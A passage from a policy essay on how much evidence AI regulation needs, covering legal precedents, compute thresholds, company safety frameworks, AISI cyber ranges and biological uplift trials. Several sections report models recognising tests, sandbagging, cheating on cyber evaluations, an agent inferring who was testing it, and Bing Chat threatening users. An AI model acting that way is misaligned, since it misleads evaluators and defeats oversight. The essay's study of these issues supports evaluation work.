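In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence should guide policy but argue that requiring strong evidence for all regulation blocks the rules that would produce that evidence. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Scientific ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to hurry with a labelling rule because the rule reduces that ignorance.

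They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. By their count, a government AI institute was the only one the United States had fully adopted by February 2025.

They argue that without such rules, the available evidence is biased towards reassurance. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report that outsiders could learn from. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

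They argue that industries have historically used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General had formally linked smoking to lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. Bommasani and colleagues add that tobacco firms had confirmed the harm in their own research, and that one executive wrote "doubt is our product". They also note that Exxon's scientists projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83% while the company publicly stressed uncertainty.

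These cases show that a demand for more research can be a delaying tactic, but not that it is one in the AI debate. They were also chosen after the danger had turned out to be real. In both, strong evidence already existed, some of it in company files. They are therefore a better argument for forcing companies to disclose what they know than for acting before there is evidence.

The two camps disagreed less than their rhetoric suggested. Lofgren and Eshoo supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections and called its public reporting requirements a positive change. Casper and colleagues concede that limited understanding can justify delaying substantive rules. The main remaining disputes were over the shutdown duty, liability, and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. SB 53 later kept most of the measures both sides could accept.

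The line between process and substance is blurry, though, because an independent assessment can delay a release and a published finding can lead to a lawsuit or a stricter law. Casper and colleagues reply that if disclosure leads to stricter rules, it will be because people found the information persuasive. That is a good answer to the fear of overreach, but the measures still have drawbacks.

### The middle positions

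In 2024, seventeen researchers, several with ties to AI companies, argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues warn that such language can serve as an excuse for delay. But the standard applied only to policies that are hard to reverse, so it still allowed light rules based on modest evidence.

By July 2025, the same seventeen, joined by three leaders of the California group, had recommended that policymakers act to produce evidence. They wanted incentives for testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who probe models in good faith. For threats such as biological attacks, they also favoured stronger defences elsewhere, such as among suppliers of biological materials, because these would reduce the risk whether or not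 AI contributed to it.

Bommasani and colleagues accept modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with past cases as evidence alongside observed harm, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They also show how little outsiders know. In a 2024 index of transparency, major developers scored an average of 31% on how they reduce risks and 15% on their models' effects on society.

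This approach covers which rules to adopt now, but not what should happen when the new evidence is alarming. The seventeen proposed a plan that matches possible findings to responses in advance, which Transformer recognised as an if-then commitment. People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Transformer adds that waiting for the capability before legislating could be too slow, because the law might take another two years. Somebody still has to choose the condition that triggers a response, as courts and legislatures have had to do in other fields.

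### Four precedents

**Leaded petrol.** The US Clean Air Act of 1970 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973, the EPA ordered refiners to cut lead in petrol in steps over five years. Manufacturers sued, arguing that the agency had to prove both that actual harm had occurred and that lead from petrol was dangerous by itself.

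That proof was almost impossible to get. People also absorbed lead from food and paint, there was no unexposed population to compare them with, and nobody could ethically poison volunteers. A three-judge panel still struck the rule down. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel wanted facts showing that car emissions added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount caused a significant health hazard.

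In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reversed a panel of its own judges by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that "endanger" means something less than actual harm, so a "significant risk" was enough, even if the harm was not probable. He reasoned that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a greater harm can justify action. This is close to the break-even rule, without the cost term. The EPA could rely on incomplete data and theoretical projections, but not on "hunches or wild guesses". Its case was stronger because it had ordered a gradual reduction of lead in gasoline, not an immediate ban. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980.

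The judges also let the EPA count lead from petrol together with lead from other sources. They compared looking at petrol alone to asking what the fifteenth sleeping pill adds to an overdose. Tests of marginal risk for AI have a similar weakness. If each of ten models adds little to what the other nine provide, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even if the ten together create a serious danger.

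**Benzene.** Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA's policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve.

OSHA had little evidence about benzene exposures below the old limit. One study found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers where 0.2 were expected, but all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals. The agency replied that it could not rule out benzene as the cause. The rule required about $266 million in capital investment and would have reduced exposure for 35,000 workers. An industry witness calculated that it would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years.

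The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1980, also by five votes to four, with no opinion that a majority fully joined. Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, held that OSHA first had to find a "significant risk" at the existing limit, because "safe" does not mean "risk-free". The agency had to show that such a risk more likely than not existed, though it could use cautious assumptions with reputable scientific support. Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could well be significant and that one in a billion could not. OSHA therefore had to prove that the risk existed, but the harm itself could still be very unlikely.

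This precedent fits worst with the "not ruled out" standard, on which AI companies have acted voluntarily. A government that tried to impose a costly rule on that basis under a similar statute would probably lose. The stricter standard also delayed protection, because OSHA did not put the same limit of 1 part per million into force until 1987, after it had estimated the risk properly.

**Antibiotics in animal feed.** Farmers in the European Union used the antibiotic virginiamycin to make animals grow faster. Regulators feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related human medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned the product. The Council of the EU banned it anyway in 1998, and Pfizer, the only producer, sued.

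In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance held that a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical" risk or on unverified conjecture. Regulators need a scientific assessment that is as thorough as possible, and the data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk. They do not have to wait for research to demonstrate the risk fully or for the harm to occur. Applying that standard, the court upheld the ban. It also allowed the Council to depart from its committee's conclusion, provided it gave reasons of comparable scientific weight.

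The word "hypothetical" had a narrower meaning in Pfizer than in the debate over SB 1047. Lofgren used it for risks without demonstrated harm. The European judges used it only for risks that lacked adequate scientific support, so a risk could pass their test before anyone had been hurt.

**Untested chemicals.** The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covered tens of thousands of chemicals, many of which nobody had tested thoroughly. To order a manufacturer to run tests, the EPA generally had to find that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or that people were exposed to it in large quantities. It also had to show that existing data were insufficient and complete a formal rulemaking that could take years. The EPA therefore often needed evidence that a chemical was dangerous before it could require the tests that would provide such evidence. By 2005, it had required tests for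 fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began in 1979, according to the Government Accountability Office.

Restricting a chemical was even harder. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of it, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option. In 2016, Congress dropped that requirement and let the EPA order tests when it needs them to evaluate a chemical, without first finding a risk.

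Casper and colleagues do not use this example, but it supports their argument better than tobacco does, because it shows that the system could fail without anyone lying. The law required regulators to meet a standard of proof before they could order tests, and Congress took forty years to remove that requirement.

### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that an early version of the bill applied "the precautionary principle" by making developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The final bill required reasonable care, which is a much weaker demand.

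The best-known wording of the principle is also weaker than a guarantee. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". This rules out one excuse for delay, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough, and it leaves room to reject a measure that costs too much.

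In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes a stronger version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever an activity might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative. Sunstein argues that this version forbids every option, because both regulation and inaction carry risks. Strict drug regulation, for example, may protect patients from dangerous products but may also keep life-saving ones from them. In his view, people who think the principle gives clear advice are overlooking some of the risks.

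The replacement of lead in petrol supports Sunstein's warning that precautions have their own risks. After regulators turned against lead, refiners relied heavily on an additive called MTBE, which reduced smog. By the end of the 1990s, it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater. McGarity, in *MTBE*, blames regulatory failure and identifies five points at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented or limited the damage. The remedy, though, was to examine the substitute as carefully as the lead. The Clean Air Act already required the EPA to make a finding about substitutes before prohibiting an additive, but not before limiting one.

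Defenders' simplest reply to Sunstein is that his objection does not apply to the Rio wording, which he accepts as sensible. The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes a consistency test, which a precaution fails if the reasoning behind it would also forbid it. A regulator using this test has to apply the same standard of evidence to the harms of acting and of not acting.

Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, limits the precautionary principle to cases where it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. In these cases, nobody has reliable probabilities, the other options include a realistic outcome that people cannot accept, and people care little about what they would gain by taking the chance. A delay of a few weeks to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons could meet these conditions. A halt of many years probably would not, because people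 care a great deal about the medical advances they might lose. Sunstein's objection is therefore strongest against precautions that sacrifice the most, and very weak against a duty to test or report.

### Where the analogies break down

Lead and benzene had already harmed people at high doses, so regulators were estimating the effects of lower doses. There is no comparable record of catastrophic AI misuse. Whether a model leads to a mass attack also depends on the choices of an attacker, who, unlike a chemical, can look for weaknesses and adapt to defences. For some AI risks, evidence as good as the EPA had on lead may therefore not be available until after the harm occurs.

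Regulators in these cases could also recover from mistakes that AI regulators might not be able to undo. Blood lead levels fell within a few years after refiners cut lead, but nobody can take back published model weights. Frontier models can also improve substantially in a few months, a much shorter time than the nine years OSHA lost over benzene.

Bommasani and colleagues say they are not claiming that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Some AI developers publicise danger signs that tobacco firms would have hidden, as OpenAI did when it published a virology score above its own trigger. But developers still choose most of the tests and decide what to release. Frontier models also have far more uses than a petrol additive, so restricting them can sacrifice many more benefits, including tools for defending against the same threats.

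A demand for evidence is easier to satisfy in AI than in toxicology, because evaluators can put thousands of questions to a model in a day and repeat the test on the next model, whereas toxicologists could not expose people to lead for a lifetime to see what happened. The Toxic Substances Control Act mistakenly required evidence of danger before the government could order tests. Such a requirement is even harder to justify for AI, because the government would be refusing information it could get quickly and cheaply.

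## Capability thresholds, from training compute to tests of dangerous skills

A law can impose duties without any evidence of danger if its threshold is something a developer can count. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. In the EU, a general-purpose model falls under the rules on systemic risk by default if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The thresholds in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act are ten times higher, at 10^26.

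### Training compute as a first filter

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate its training compute:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust it.

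Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published. This is nearly four times the European threshold but well under the American one.

This calculation does not measure danger. With the same amount of compute, Llama would have crossed the European threshold whatever data Meta had trained it on. Legislators rely on the general pattern that models trained with more compute tend to be better at most things, including dangerous ones. In return, they get a threshold that developers can check before training starts and that does not depend on how thoroughly anyone tests the model.

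Training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on the text adds about 5 × 10^22. The total is less than a tenth of the European threshold, even counting the compute used to generate the training data, as the AI Act's preamble does. The small model would not match the large one, but it could be much more capable than its compute suggests. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for them cost more than $5 million.

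Efficient training has a similar effect. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

The count also leaves out the compute a model uses when it works on a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, usually limits each attempt at its standard hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks within that limit. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt, although its training compute was the same.

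The best defence of compute thresholds is that they are only a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use them to decide which models to examine more closely, but not which safeguards a model needs. The EU's rules work roughly this way. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as one that does. Under the break-even rule, a false alarm does little harm if it leads only to tests and paperwork.

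This defence does not apply to dangerous models that fall below the threshold. California's and New York's laws have no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model, so a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is not covered until legislators change the definition. Compute is a reasonable basis for requiring tests of large models, but compute below the threshold is poor evidence that a model is safe.

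### How company frameworks use capability

Companies try to measure dangerous skills more directly. Anthropic published the first framework for doing so in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under these frameworks, a company typically starts with a threat scenario, defines a capability threshold that would make the scenario realistic, tests whether a model has reached it, and specifies safeguards if it has.

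Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons in the first row of its table. A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with an undergraduate science degree make and deploy such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The safeguards are Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, and security controls against theft of the model.

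A second biological threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it can stand in for world-leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, on a team that has recent PhDs and millions of dollars. The other two thresholds cover AI systems that could sabotage the work of organisations that rely on them, and AI that automates research. The table has no row for cyberattacks.

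The policy does not specify which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, because Anthropic says it cannot yet be highly specific in advance. Instead, it recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. This prevents an outdated test from settling the matter, but outsiders cannot know beforehand what result would make Anthropic act. Anthropic expects to meet the standard itself for known weapons but does not promise to meet it at every threshold regardless of what its competitors do.

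OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for each type of danger. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to use. OpenAI treats numerical triggers, such as the 31% on the virology questions, only as indications.

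A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The second is easier to test because evaluators can build a hardened target themselves.

Google DeepMind's equivalent is the critical capability level, at which a model could pose a severe risk without additional safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that starts with early-warning tests, continues with a broader assessment and ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) adds another type of threshold, the tracked capability level, in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety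 Framework v3.1*, calls this an improvement but describes the governance section as thin and the framework as still dependent on the company's own judgement.

All three companies share that dependence. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report in only two cases. One is when the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. The other is when the company's oversight trust asks for a review.

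### Crossing a threshold and failing to rule it out

One convincing demonstration can show that a model has a dangerous capability. Ruling it out is much harder, because it means showing that nobody could get the model to do the task with a realistic amount of effort.

Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts, and attempts are independent. Testers who tried ten times would have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of seeing no successes. An attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once. Ten failures in ten tests are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. More attempts narrow this range, but they do not help if the testers use the model badly in all of them.

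Anthropic met this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed it to release a model if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the model had passed a threshold and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Opus 4 was somewhere in between, so Anthropic released it with the ASL-3 safeguards as a provisional precaution. The company released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 the same day under ordinary protections, because it could still rule out the danger for that model.

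OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company had warned in June that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent had reached that level, but it treated the system as High and switched on the matching safeguards.

Both decisions make sense under the break-even rule, because the main harm from a false alarm was that some biologists could not get answers to legitimate questions. Withdrawing a widely used model would have needed better evidence.

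Precautionary labels do make it harder to compare the evidence on different models, though. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra the same High rating in biology, although Astra had scored far above the virologists' average. The ratings show which safeguards applied to each model but not how strong the evidence was. A framework could avoid this by reporting levels of protection and confidence separately.

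In early August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking capabilities. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. Stronger evidence arrived within weeks, and Astra received a Critical rating in September. If OpenAI had waited for that rating before tightening security, it would have spent up to four weeks developing a model with Critical capabilities under weaker controls.

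### The UK's cyber ranges

The best public evidence on the Critical rating comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. A range tests whether a model can link many steps into a complete attack, whereas older hacking tests are mostly separate puzzles.

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the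 ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished both ranges. AISI then needed a harder one. It spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI followed good security practice and deliberately left no way in.

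| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete attacks | Median cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | – |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
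| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | $429, 42.6 hours |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168, 15.4 hours |

The models started on a computer with network access but no passwords, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how they formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

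Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure capability rather than what a member of the public could do with the released models. Automated software protected the computers, but no security team was watching for intruders. One Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones.

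These advantages matter, but they did not make the range easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed it every time. Other conditions could have held the models back, and AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model might improve the results. There were few runs, but enough for this purpose, because 12 successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%.

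AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the results as a sign of rapid progress since April and as support for OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results fit the second definition of Critical well, because the models received only a goal and devised a novel attack on a hardened target. They are weaker evidence for the first definition, which requires attacks on many real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, comes closer to testing that, because it had the model look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Despite these limits, the rating looks justified, because OpenAI's definition requires only one of the two abilities.

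### Weak capability elicitation

A test result can only be as good as the capability elicitation behind it, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. Testers choose the instructions, tools, number of attempts and run-time compute, and a poor choice makes a model look safer than it is.

The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked AI models by hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only Claude Mythos broke all the way into a live network. Other models then caught up with the help of a cheap harness, which is software that helps a model use its tools and keep track of its work. A regulator who had relied on the first ranking would have concluded that only one developer had a model that needed attention.

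The compute limit in AISI's standard tests has the same effect, which AISI knowingly accepts so that it can compare models over time. By that measure, the length of hacking tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. But results obtained under the limit understate what the models can do, so they can be useful for tracking a trend and still be misleading when used to rule out a danger. On the ranges, where AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, performance was still improving at that limit.

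Developers could leave a safety margin for such errors. Anthropic's first policy tried this with a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the threshold, measured in training compute adjusted for better methods. The company replaced the buffer with more general requirements in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise number. That was a fair point about the figure, but immature science is a reason for a wider margin. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that only seven of 12 company policies covered capability elicitation at all. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

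### Models that recognise tests

Tests can also mislead if a model detects that it is being tested. Researchers have found that recent models can often distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use, and that some behave differently when they do. A model might follow its rules more carefully during a test, or deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Hiding a test from a model is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that its staff had placed an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. It was not trying to cheat on a safety test, but a model that could do the same during an evaluation would have a good idea of who was testing it.

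Test awareness mainly weakens evidence of safety. If a model breaks into a network, it has the skill whether or not it knew the network was fake. If it fails, or behaves well for a long time, the reason may be that it recognised it was being tested. Anthropic's policy acknowledges this problem for its most advanced threshold, where AI systems may do much of the research behind a risk assessment. It recommends that developers consider whether AI has manipulated much of the key evidence.

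High scores can be wrong too. In July 2026, AISI said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, meaning that models sometimes reached the goal by a route the testers had not intended. Counting these runs as successes overstates the skill being tested, so evaluators also have to read what the models did.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. AISI's standard hacking tasks became saturated in spring 2026. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even under the compute limit, so AISI could only very roughly estimate how much harder a task the model could complete. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to make even a rough estimate.

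Commercial testers had the same trouble. David Slater, co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, said the company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026)). He thought the industry was still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

A saturated test can overstate a model's ability as well as hide its limits. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, the perfect score would have been a poor guide to how well Astra could attack up-to-date software.

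Harder tests take time to build, and models may soon solve them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. Two models solved it the first time AISI tested them. The institute can add live defenders and larger networks, but if each range takes five months to build and models solve it on first use, evaluators will spend most of their time without a test that the best models might fail.

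### Thresholds that companies rewrite

Companies can also change the threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI removed manipulation from its *Preparedness Framework*, choosing to handle it through usage rules and monitoring instead. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate safeguards, and might release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above medium risk. That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so it might not have stopped OpenAI from releasing Astra.

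The new thresholds drew criticism at the time for being vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said it was "very unclear" how much assurance the safeguards against misuse would need to provide. It also described the Critical threshold for cyberattacks as extremely high, though an OpenAI model reached that threshold 17 months later.

Anthropic has revised its policy more often. The policy's first version had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic made this a checkpoint that would trigger more testing instead of automatic safeguards, because it no longer thought that level of ability required ASL-3. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It argued that a few employees who might steal a model added little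 to the risk from the many people who might jailbreak it.

The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did, if necessary by pausing. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. GovAI thought it was better on balance to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow. That is a good argument against false promises, but it also means that the old threshold would probably not have triggered a pause when one was most needed.

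The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to judge a revision. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if effective training compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that progress has to speed up in absolute terms. If AI made research much faster but other sources of progress slowed by the same amount, the model would not cross the threshold.

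Anthropic justifies the change by saying that the threshold should detect runaway improvement, and that steady progress is not a sign of it. This is plausible, but the change also makes the threshold harder to reach while AI is doing a growing share of the company's research. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is making such a correction sincerely or for convenience, because it can offer a sensible explanation either way and has the best information.

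Some revisions have added to the rules. Anthropic added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and Google DeepMind has added tracked capability levels. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its own policy, but in May 2026 it included manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how it meets legal requirements, because the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to cover that risk.

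Companies could make revisions to their thresholds easier to trust by testing each new model against both the old and new thresholds for a while and publishing both results. If a model crossed only the old threshold, readers would know that the revision had changed the result and could judge the company's reasons for making it.

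## Controlled trials of whether AI helps people cause harm

Most capability tests measure what a model can do by itself, but many thresholds concern what it enables people to do. An uplift trial measures this more directly. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model, give everyone the same safe substitute for a harmful task, and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated than people who don't.

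The substitute may be a written plan for experts to grade, a set of problems to solve at a computer, or laboratory work with harmless materials. Each measures something different, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift figures across them. Researchers have not yet agreed on standards for such trials or even on a definition of uplift, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

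### Written plans

RAND, a research institute, published one of the first trials in January 2024. It assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a 2023 chatbot. Experts then judged how viable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value for the difference between the two groups as 0.64. This means that if the chatbots had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least as large 64% of the time. The result was therefore not statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires a figure below 5%. Some teams also had trouble with chatbots refusing their requests, so the study partly tested the chatbots' safeguards.

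A few days later, OpenAI published a trial of 50 students and 50 biologists with doctorates. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists who had GPT-4 as well as the internet scored 0.88 points higher than those with the internet alone, and the students who had both scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Anthropic's trials of May 2025, which contributed to its decision to activate ASL-3 safeguards, found larger effects. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. For Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without those safeguards, the ratio was 1.70. The groups were small, and a plan that scores 2.5 times as high is not necessarily 2.5 times as likely to work, because a single mistake can make it fail.

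In April 2026, Anthropic reported a later trial that counted such mistakes. The company gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure, and graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and their protocols were significantly better than those of six people with only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable only if the average fell below 1.8.

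The same trial shows that small groups reveal little about the difference between two models. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, while ten using the older Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6. The newer model may have been less helpful, but the earlier group could also spread its work over an extra day, and the gap could be due to chance.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against a crop disease with Claude Mythos 5. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. Anthropic considered this its strongest sign that the model could replace rare expertise. However, six pairs are too few to show that the specialists' advantage had disappeared, and no pair worked without the model, so the exercise could not measure how large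 the advantage was without it. Anthropic's September judgement that Mythos 5.1 could not replace such experts also depends mostly on exercises with people, as MCNAIR pointed out in an outside review.

The largest trial of written plans came from Amazon. Gupta and colleagues had 527 teams of non-experts plan simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing which teams had used the model. The model materially improved only the plans for radiological attacks, even though some of its instructions in the other areas were as good as an expert teacher's.

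The study also measured how much the model improved existing plans. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. No group revised without it, so this part of the study cannot separate the model's help from the benefit of an extra day's work.

### Laboratory work

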